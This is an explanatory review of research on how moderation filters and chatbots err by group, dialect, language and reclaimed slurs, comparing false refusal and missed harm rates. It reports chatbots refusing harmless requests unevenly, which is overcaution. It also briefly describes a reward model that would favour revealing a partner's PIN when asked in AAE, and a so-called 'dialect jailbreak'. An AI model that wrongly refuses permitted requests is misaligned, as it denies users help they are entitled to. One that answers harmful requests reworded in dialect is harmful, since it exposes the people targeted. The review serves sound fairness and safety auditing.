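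All of these requests were harmful, so refusing was correct, and the groups with more refusals had lower rates of missed harm. This counts against a simple claim that AI systems protect minorities less. Someone who wants equal error rates might still object that the models refused requests attacking Mexicans more readily than requests attacking French people, which left the French less protected.

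Together with Llama's false refusals about Jewish people, these results suggest that some chatbots are too quick to refuse any request that names certain minorities. Such a model refuses more harmless requests about a group, but also more requests that attack it. This differs from group B's situation, where harmful and harmless messages are hard to tell apart. The two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, because Al Hasan and Biswas tested a smaller Llama model on different prompts.

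Models can refuse more often when a request targets people who belong to two groups. Khorramrouz and Levy found that when models rarely refused requests targeting a religion or nationality, adding a transgender identity often raised the refusal rate sharply. When models frequently refused requests targeting a nationality or religion, adding "men" or "women" usually produced a rate between the rates for each group alone. But all of the templates named their targets outright, so the study can't show whether the models would also refuse requests that use coded phrases, which the filters handled worst.

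### Measuring refusals by group

Researchers who discard refusals before looking for bias can miss unequal refusal rates. Many discard them because a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request" gives them little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found a disparity that this practice would hide. The study asked three small models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or sharing a workplace. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set of prompts, about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

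Discarding the refusals in the first set leaves 17 answers about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. A researcher can check these answers for insults or stereotypes, but can't tell from their content that the model answered far less often about North Koreans.

Putting the refusals back doesn't help if the scoring method treats each one as an unbiased answer. Suppose half of Llama's remaining answers about each group were biased. With refusals included, the rate of biased responses would be about 14% for North Koreans and 33% for Americans, so the group that the model refused more often would appear better treated. Kashif and colleagues found this effect when they included refusals. The gap between the groups shrank in the scores from one word list and from the two AI judges that could usefully distinguish biased from unbiased answers.

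One other word list appeared to detect the difference, but only because it contained "can", which the software extracted from "can't" in every refusal. A judge that reads one response at a time may identify a refusal as unhelpful, but it can't detect whether the model refuses another group less often.

The remedy is to count refusals separately for each group and report them beside the scores for the answers. This requires some care:

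- **The mix of prompts has to match.** If one group has more toxic prompts, a model will refuse it more often even if it treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculated each group's refusal rates for benign and toxic prompts separately, then weighted the two by the mix in the whole collection. For Llama-3-8B, this changed some groups' rates by up to 1.16 percentage points.
- **The software has to recognise refusals.** Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans contained a curly apostrophe in "can't", which a standard search pattern missed. Without a correction, the ratio between the groups on the second set of prompts would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.
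- **Partial refusals need their own category.** Models more often began answers about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI, even though Llama refused prompts about North Koreans more often. Counting a disclaimer as a refusal would have hidden part of the gap.

Sanctions, rather than nationality, may explain Llama's North Korean result. But earlier work had found unequal refusals where sanctions were not a factor. According to Kashif and colleagues, Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2 refused harmless prompts with Muslim-associated names far more often than those with white-associated names.

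Refusals can also depend on the identity a model is told to adopt. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a survey about abortion as 627 different women. The model refused at least once for 8.1% of the white women and 75.0% of those in the "Other" racial category. It also refused more often for women who were young, religious or less educated, so race may explain only part of this difference. Discarding the refusals would have removed many of the women whose experiences of stigma the survey was meant to measure.

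### Which groups and systems fit

The evidence supports the premise for some groups and filters, but much less for chatbots:

| Group | Filters for posts | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | Both errors | Often more protection from toxic requests, especially about transgender people |
| Black people | More false refusals, and probably more missed harm from subtle abuse | False refusals in some models |
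| Jewish and Muslim people | Mainly more false refusals | More protection from toxic requests, with more false refusals about Jewish people in one model |
| Disabled people | Mainly missed harm, but false refusals from Google's service | More missed harm in one model |
| Asian and Latino people | Mainly missed harm | Latino people had more false refusals in one model |

LGBTQ people are the clearest real counterpart to group B, at least in the filters. A single threshold change can't solve their problem, because their harmless posts often contain words that raise the score, while some of the worst attacks on them don't. A more lenient threshold would probably make matters worse for Asian and Latino people, since filters already miss too much of the abuse aimed at them.

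Even these patterns vary by service. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted, and that the systems disagreed more for some groups than for others. An operator therefore can't assume that its own filter has the faults found in a published audit.

Much of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five filters in 2024, when some of the underlying models were already a year old, and the tests of Twitch ended in January 2025. The chatbot audits cover GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Kashif and colleagues studied refusals from only one model, which has 8 billion parameters. Smaller models may react more crudely to single words, so these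 rates are poor estimates for the largest current systems.

Studies of newer models still find unequal false refusals. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of neutral English prompts about a "Black person" but none of the prompts in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. These results suggest that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested prompts on political topics that included a biography of an imaginary user. Refusal rates were 17.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Llama 4 Scout's refusal rates varied more with the user's race and ideology than with gender, age or education.

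Neither set of results includes a missed harm rate for the same groups. The results are good evidence that some newer chatbots still refuse harmless requests unevenly, but they don't show whether those chatbots also give more harmful answers about the people they refuse.

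## Is dialect mistaken for harm?

Studies of dialect come closer than those audits to examining what a community's members write themselves. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE, which some researchers call AAVE or AAL), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Filters trained on the usual collections of abusive tweets flag it too often, although some of the measured excess may come from how researchers identified the dialect. There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is mixed.

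### The 2019 studies

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated how likely each tweet in two collections was to be in African American English, then compared these estimates with crowdworkers' labels for abuse. In the first collection, the estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but close to zero with "hate speech". In the second, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the label "abusive".

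They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on AAE and on "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of mostly white areas:

| Collection | Dialect | Tweets wrongly classified as offensive or abusive | Tweets wrongly classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AAE | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| First | White-aligned | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Second | AAE | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Second | White-aligned | 4.5% | 30.5% |

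AAE writers had more false refusals, but the classifiers also let through less of their abuse (or spam, which the second collection also labels). A filter that flags a group's writing too readily produces this pattern, which differs from group B's problem. The last column counts abuse by AAE writers, not abuse aimed at them, so it can't show whether the classifiers protected Black users.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets. They then tested the classifiers on new tweets from people who mostly wrote African American English (AAE) and people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. One classifier rated 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets, and 4.9% hateful, compared with 1.9%. Across all five classifiers, only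 one statistically significant difference went the other way, for a racism label that the classifier hardly ever used. Nobody had checked which of the new tweets were abusive, so these are flagging rates, not false refusal rates.

### How dialect comes to resemble abuse

The general text used to train language models contains little African American English (AAE). *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Deas and colleagues, who found that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Automated filters for quality and toxicity had removed a disproportionate amount of it.

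AAE can be too common in collections of abusive text, because researchers often find candidate texts by searching for words on a list of hateful terms. Davidson and colleagues explain that AAE speakers use some of these words often, so one of the five collections contained too much AAE. A model's training data may therefore contain little AAE in ordinary writing and a lot in examples marked as offensive.

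The people who label the examples add to the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, using different workers for each version of the task. Without extra information, workers answered yes for AAE tweets 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the task named the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. A survey of the field, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), warns that such prompts can also encourage annotators' biases.

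The same labellers can cause both kinds of error. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). A filter trained on these labellers' ratings would block more of what Black users write and miss more of the abuse aimed at them, which is group B's situation. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale.

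*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that classifiers may learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even when the training labels are perfect. If AAE is more common in the abusive training examples than in the harmless ones, dialect words help a classifier predict the label. The classifier will then also be more likely to label a harmless tweet abusive if it contains those words.

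Chatbots can acquire a similar bias from reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in standard English and in an AAE translation. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models and reached 7 points for two.

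Some of these mistakes affect refusals directly. One reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot trained with that reward model could learn to answer harmful requests in AAE that it would refuse in standard English. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour replies in standard English even when the user writes in AAE.

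### Dialect or profanity?

AAE speakers use some words casually that filters treat as profanity, which makes the 2019 results harder to interpret. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless AAE equivalent, a score of 95%. Someone could argue that Perspective misjudged the swearing rather than the dialect. The writer loses the post either way, but the distinction affects the remedy, because developers could correct a filter's response to a few words more easily than its response to a dialect's grammar and spelling.

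Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either "bitch" or the spelling of the N-word that ends in "a". Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the N-word spelling, the classifier with the largest gaps rated 57.8% of AAE tweets hateful, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But another classifier rated AAE tweets containing "bitch" hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

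For the classifier with the largest gaps, those two words explain no more than about a quarter of the overall gap. It flagged about 22% of all AAE tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with about 8% of white-aligned tweets. It flagged nearly every tweet with either word, but the words appeared in at most about 4% of AAE tweets and 0.65% of white-aligned tweets. Other swear words may account for some of the remaining gap.

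Automatic dialect detection can also distort these results. Both 2019 papers identified AAE with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from 59 million tweets with known locations. Later work, including *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), has used it too. The model learned which words were typical of areas with different racial make-ups. If swear words help the model identify AAE, it will pick out AAE tweets that contain swearing and miss many that don't. This would make a toxicity filter look harsher on the dialect than it is, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

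*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compares 10,000 tweets that a dialect detector labeled African American English (AAE) with 10,000 that it labeled standard English. A toxicity model scored the AAE tweets 1.8 times as high on average. But the detector's label can be a poor guide to dialect. One tweet labeled AAE contains only "Smh" (shaking my head), which people of every background use. The tweets also weren't matched for meaning, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, so the ratio can't show how much of the difference was error.

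As a partial check that did not depend on the detector, Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on tweets by 374 African American and 3,184 white people who had reported their own race. The classifier from the first collection gave the African Americans' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for the white people's. The ratio was 1.5, compared with 2.1 for tweets sorted by the detector. The detector may have exaggerated the gap, but the gap could also be smaller here because the African Americans didn't write every tweet in AAE.

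Biased labels probably distort the results in the other direction. Sap and colleagues counted a false refusal only when a classifier flagged a tweet that crowdworkers had labeled inoffensive. If the workers had mistaken a friendly AAE tweet for an offensive one and the classifier flagged it too, the study counted that as a correct decision.

More careful comparisons still find a bias. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six tools on tweets, YouTube reviews and two sets of interviews. They controlled for grammar and types of word, and compared sentences with similar meanings. Heavy use of AAE expressions still raised most tools' scores, and the effect was larger in the online text than in the interviews.

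One of their pairs contains no swearing. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. A version of the open-source tool Detoxify designed to reduce bias scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. The tools may have mistaken "fuhgit" for a disguised swear word, but that would still be a misreading of dialect spelling.

### What translated prompts can show

Researchers can keep the meaning fixed by translating a text into several dialects, but the translation can introduce its own differences, as two results from Mire and colleagues show. When software translated standard English into AAE, all 17 reward models scored the standard version higher. When people translated real AAE texts into standard English, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

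In both cases, more models preferred the original than preferred the translation. The reward models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward writing. AAE speakers rated one part of the translation method at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The human translations aren't a clean test either, because the models had no prompt to judge them against. The 4-point drop in accuracy comes entirely from software translations, so it may overstate the problem for real AAE.

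Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used translation to audit filters for AI image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in AAE and in Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. They tested NSFW-T, an open-source text filter, and OpenAI's moderation service, among others:

| Dialect | NSFW-T false refusal rate | NSFW-T missed harm rate | OpenAI missed harm rate |
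|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 74.6% |

OpenAI's service flagged less than 0.3% of harmless prompts in every dialect. For AAE, one filter wrongly refused about twice as many harmless prompts, while the other missed slightly more harm. An operator who knew only that filters are biased against AAE could not tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

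The figures also show that changing the threshold could fix the problem for AAE but not for Chicano English. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts formed bell curves of equal width, NSFW-T's AUC would be about 0.87 for standard English, 0.88 for AAE and 0.73 for Chicano English. The filter therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts about as well in AAE as in standard English, but gives both kinds higher scores in AAE, so a higher threshold could correct the error. It separates them much less well in Chicano English, where no threshold could bring both error rates back to their standard English levels. A separate threshold for AAE would also depend on detecting the dialect correctly.

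A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 52.4% of harmful prompts in AAE and 37.3% in standard English. Blocking these prompts was correct, although Kim and colleagues describe the higher rate in AAE as over-flagging. AAE speakers are disadvantaged by LatentGuard's false refusal rate, which was 8.1% for AAE and 3.8% for standard English.

Unfamiliar text might confuse any filter, so Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until each prompt was as far from the original as its dialect version, according to a model that represents meaning numerically. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false refusal rate, but they explain more of the dialect's effect on OpenAI's service. Typos matched to Jamaican English raised its missed harm rate by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for the dialect itself.

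The translations remain a weak point. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and GPT-5.4 changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell" in one AAE prompt and described a skateboarder's jump as "a sick jump trick and stuff" in another. A filter might react to "hell" or "sick" rather than to AAE. To check the translations, Kim and colleagues had another model turn them back into standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. But translating "tired as hell" back could remove the word that affected the filter.

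Some image generators change the picture instead of refusing the request. PromptGuard, a safety method that adds its own hidden text to a request, noticeably disrupted about 20% of images for harmless standard prompts and between 40% and 50% for harmless prompts in the five dialects. Disruption here means a drop in how well the picture matched the request, which can have other causes. Without a safety method, dialect made little difference to how harmful the images were, so the bias came mainly from how the text was processed.

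Kim and colleagues also tested whether missing training examples could cause the bias. When they trained a filter only on standard English, its false refusal rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. Making dialect prompts 1% of the training data reduced the difference to under 0.2 points. Real dialects vary more than GPT-5.4's versions of them, so 1% might not be enough in practice.

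### Sounding Black and saying so

A chatbot can also infer a person's race from dialect and treat them differently. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that language models show what the researchers called covert prejudice. They gave models texts in AAE and standard English without mentioning race and asked about the writers. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for AAE writers and were more likely to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death. Yet the models described African Americans more positively when a prompt named them. According to Haq and Saldías, the contrast was strongest in models trained on human feedback, including GPT-4.

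Later work supports the finding about judgements but shows little evidence of a similar gap in refusals. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more dialect bias when they compare two texts. Llama 3.1 8B refused to judge 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of standard ones when shown them one at a time, and 11% of each when shown them in pairs. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. Llama usually refused on the grounds that it should not profile individuals, which is reasonable, so many of these refusals may not have been errors.

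Haq and Saldías tested whether chatbots respond differently to people who say they are Black and people who write in AAE. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with an introduction such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The others had no introduction, and the instruction was in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English.

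Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 sentences, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. In the rest it evaded the task, often by asking for the full prompt. These evasions were very uneven:

| Version of the request | Evasions | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction as a Black man | 630 | 29% |
| AAE instruction, no introduction | 116 | 5% |
| Standard instruction, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
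| Singaporean instruction, no introduction | 16 | 1% |

Users who wrote in AAE got far fewer refusals than users who said they were Black, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak". But Gemma evaded requests slightly more often in AAE than in standard English, so AAE didn't weaken its safeguards. Only Singaporean English produced fewer evasions than standard English.

Much of the difference probably comes from the introduction itself. The introductions as a white man and as a Singaporean man produced 848 evasions in total, an average rate of about 19%. An opening line about being a sales executive may have confused Gemma about the task. Haq and Saldías found that, after adjusting for the difficulty of the prompts, stating a Black identity raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 points compared with stating a white one.

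The study can't show whether African American English helps harmful requests get through, because the sentences it used were sensitive but harmless. Only the instruction was in dialect, and it included the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". The study's clearest finding is that a chatbot that remembers a user's stated race may serve that person worse, even when they write in standard English.

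### Ten African languages

If sparse training text causes errors with dialects, it should cause larger ones with languages that models have seen even less. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The chatbot Grok 3 wrote safe and unsafe prompts set in African countries, such as a question about registering a charity in Goma and a request for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency there. Native speakers labelled the prompts and checked machine translations of them, which gave about 1,000 test prompts per language.

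Nearly half of the dedicated guard models scored 53.1% or less on F1 in the African languages, although they only had to decide whether each prompt was safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while most of the others mostly flagged safe ones. Larger models weren't always better, as the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter one. Commercial chatbots made far fewer errors of both kinds. The best open model, which had been adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%.

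The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge how safely ten chatbots answered. Some were almost as safe in the African languages as in English, and others were much less so:

| Model | Safety score, African languages | Safety score, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

Weaker models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply was incoherent or in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance. A test that counts only harmful answers would record these replies as safe. But the harm in the request didn't cause the failure, and the model may give an equally useless reply to a harmless question. As it gets better at the language, it could start answering the harmful requests too.

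Fine-tuning on the new data helped, with one exception. The F1 score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, rose from 75.5% to 86.8% in the African languages. A small African-adapted model's safety score rose from 50.5 to 73.9 when it was trained on plain pairs of requests and replies, but fell to 38.5 when it was trained to write a safety label before each reply. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so the gains may be smaller on real users' requests.

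Sabadin and colleagues tested whether false refusals and missed harm affect the same language. They ran five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, on contrasting hateful and harmless texts in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds of text less well than individual native speakers did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew. One system had its most false refusals and its most missed harm in the same language.

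They also found that when an audit reports only false refusals, a language the system handles very poorly can appear to be the most fairly treated. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language will flag few harmless texts, but it will also miss most abuse.

### Current models

Studies of recent commercial models show that language still affects refusals, but people who write in less common languages are not always worse off. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, for instance, GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts in English but not in Swahili.

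Azime and colleagues found the opposite pattern while choosing a model to judge the chatbots' answers. Claude Fable 5 failed or declined to judge 10.8% of answers to safe prompts in the African languages and 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the answers to safe prompts. For unsafe prompts, Gemini blocked 36.3% of judgements in the African languages and 5.2% in English, while GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost none in either. Judging an answer is legitimate even when the original request was harmful, so these blocks were also false refusals. But the task is unusual, and the rates may not apply to ordinary users' requests.

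None of these results shows how often the latest commercial chatbots wrongly refuse requests in AAE, or how often they give harmful answers to them. GPT-5.6 Luna's strong results in ten African languages suggest that the most capable models may cope well with unfamiliar wording. But they don't settle the question for AAE, because a lack of data isn't the only difficulty. People who label examples can mistake AAE for rudeness, which is less likely to happen with Yoruba, and a more capable model can learn that mistake more accurately. To measure these error rates, researchers would need AAE speakers to write harmful and harmless requests, along with Standard English versions that they agree mean the same.

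## Can systems tell reclaimed slurs from attacks?

A reclaimed slur, unlike dialect, may not change the wording of a message, so a gay man greeting his friends and a stranger insulting them may type identical words. In tests so far, explaining reclamation to a system has often made it more lenient but not much better at distinguishing the two uses.

### Pride, camaraderie and the speaker

*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) explains the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use a slur publicly to express pride in their group, and present it as a fitting name for the group. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and don't offer it to anyone else. Jeshion's examples include the N-word and "bitch".

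People a slur doesn't target may also use it once pride reclamation is well established, but not when the reclamation is insular. The speaker's identity therefore matters less for a friendly use of "queer" (pride reclamation) than for a friendly use of the N-word (insular reclamation).

Reclamation is also slow. Activists in New York handed out a flyer called "Queers Read This" at the 1990 Pride parade, but other people went on using "queer" as an insult. A word can carry both meanings for decades, so a list that bans or permits it outright will either block some friendly uses or allow some attacks.

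Claudia Bianchi, another philosopher, argues that the speaker matters because people who reclaim a slur echo the insult to show that they reject it, much as someone might repeat a foolish remark sarcastically. This works only if listeners recognise the rejection, and belonging to the group the slur targets is strong evidence of it. An outsider may be just as ironic, but anyone who overhears could take the remark for a real insult. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, instead proposes that a slur gives its target a subordinate role and its speaker a dominant one. A member of the targeted group is presumably in a poor position to claim the dominant role.

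A speaker's membership in the targeted group is only a rough guide to whether they are reclaiming a slur. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders can successfully reclaim a slur in special circumstances. Members of a group can also use a slur to demean one another.

### Drag queens and non-binary tweeters

Drag queens often trade playful insults. Linguists call this mock impoliteness and think it helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. In an early study, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity filter. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

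An undated project page, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, describes a retest of 20 examples from that study. Perspective had flagged ten harmless replies to abuse and missed ten politely worded hateful posts. Newer language models classified about 70% to 80% of the examples correctly when they answered immediately, and did better when they reasoned first and made 12 or 16 attempts. Guessing would get half right, and 20 examples are too few for a reliable estimate.

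Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the author's identity matters. They took tweets such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker" from people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and made 109 templates by replacing the slur with a blank. They then filled the blanks with eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, two to each text, once assuming the author was in-group and once assuming the author was out-group.

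The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was out-group. So for roughly two thirds of the texts, the right decision depended on who wrote them. A filter that receives only the text can't make the right decision for both groups of authors at any threshold.

Part of this difference comes from the definition of harm that Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, applied only to out-group authors. In-group authors counted as causing harm only if they made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. A definition that treated an insult between two trans people as harmful would probably have produced a smaller difference.

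The study reports the models' precision and recall, from which it is possible to estimate their false refusal rates. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful in-group texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Out of 100 texts, about 15.5 would be harmful and GPT-3.5 would flag 15 of them. It would also flag about 68 of the 84.5 harmless ones, a false refusal rate of 81%. The table gives estimates for all three language models, first with the post alone and then with a statement that the author was in-group, plus four worked examples of how to use that fact:

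| Model | False refusal rate, post alone | Missed harm rate, post alone | False refusal rate, author and examples | Missed harm rate, author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 3% | 37% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 | 70% | 10% | 21% | 22% |
| Mistral | 38% | 35% | 11% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 became better at separating harmful from harmless texts, since their false refusals fell much further than their missed harms rose. Mistral mostly became more lenient. Telling the models only that the author was an in-group member, without the examples, helped much less.

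These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts by queer people. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that the filter Detoxify already rated highly toxic, and some of the substituted slurs may have made the sentences unnatural.

The models also relied heavily on which slur a text contained. When the models had only the post, the slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% in the annotators' judgements. The models gave their highest scores to texts with the same three slurs, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

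Dorn and colleagues report that models performed worst on 464 texts with clear signs of an in-group author, such as the word "us", with no model's F1 exceeding 0.24. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the researchers' university, Cohen (2024) misreads this as models being right less than 24% of the time. F1 isn't the share of correct answers, and it tends to be low when harmful texts are rare. The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful.

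However, when the models were given only the post, their false refusal rates were lower on these texts than on the whole set, at roughly 60% for GPT-3.5, 45% for LLaMA 2 and 28% for Mistral. The models may therefore have used some of the clues to the author's identity, though they still flagged far too many posts.

### Three slurs and nine systems

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing filters like it with language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether such models handle reclaimed slurs any better. It used 300 posts from IYKYK, a corpus labelled by members of the targeted communities, who often disagreed with one another. A hundred posts contained the N-word, a hundred an anti-gay slur and a hundred "bitch". At least five people labelled each post, and Chance and Chang took the majority's answer as correct.

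They paired four moderation systems with general-purpose models from the same families:

- OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4o
- Meta's Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 8B
- Google's ShieldGemma with Gemma 2 9B
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildLlama 7B

Perspective served as the baseline.

None of the systems agreed well with the communities. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. On the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They generally did best on "bitch" and worst on the N-word, where nearly every score was negative and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04.

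About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after Chance and Chang gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its overall accuracy was 37%, which implies that it missed about a tenth of the derogatory posts and was therefore slightly less likely to flag an insult than a friendly use of the same word.

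Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the N-word and the anti-gay slur, nearly always as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that friendly use within a group does neither, so these were false refusals even under Llama Guard 3's own policy. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear, because it prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group.

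OpenAI's service often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but it scored many derogatory posts containing "bitch" close to zero for hate and low for harassment.

Jeshion's distinction doesn't explain why the N-word was hardest, since Jeshion treats "bitch" as an insular case too. Chance and Chang suggest that systems may handle "bitch" better because its reclaimed use is widespread among dominant groups. The models' written explanations offer some suggestive support, since they often mentioned LGBTQ people for friendly uses of the anti-gay slur but referred vaguely to "communities" for friendly uses of the N-word. The study can't establish the cause.

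Some of the disagreement may also arise because the annotators were told to assume that each author was in-group, while the models' basic instructions didn't mention the author. A model could interpret a post correctly and still give a different answer because it treated the author as an outsider.

### Telling a guard that reclaimed use is allowed

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems by changing their instructions. ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy, so they added a statement to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. If ShieldGemma could apply this exception, its scores would fall for reclaimed posts and stay the same for derogatory ones.

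The scores fell for both, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The result varied by slur:

| Posts | Change in score, reclaimed | Change in score, derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| "Bitch" | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The new sentence protected insults using the N-word almost as much as friendly uses, and it protected insults using "bitch" more than friendly uses. The wider gap between friendly uses and insults across all three slurs probably comes mostly from the anti-gay slur.

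ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts nevertheless rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. The cut-off was 0.5, so a drop of 0.13 changed the verdict only for posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, which made up the majority, so lowering nearly all the scores corrected many more verdicts than it made wrong.

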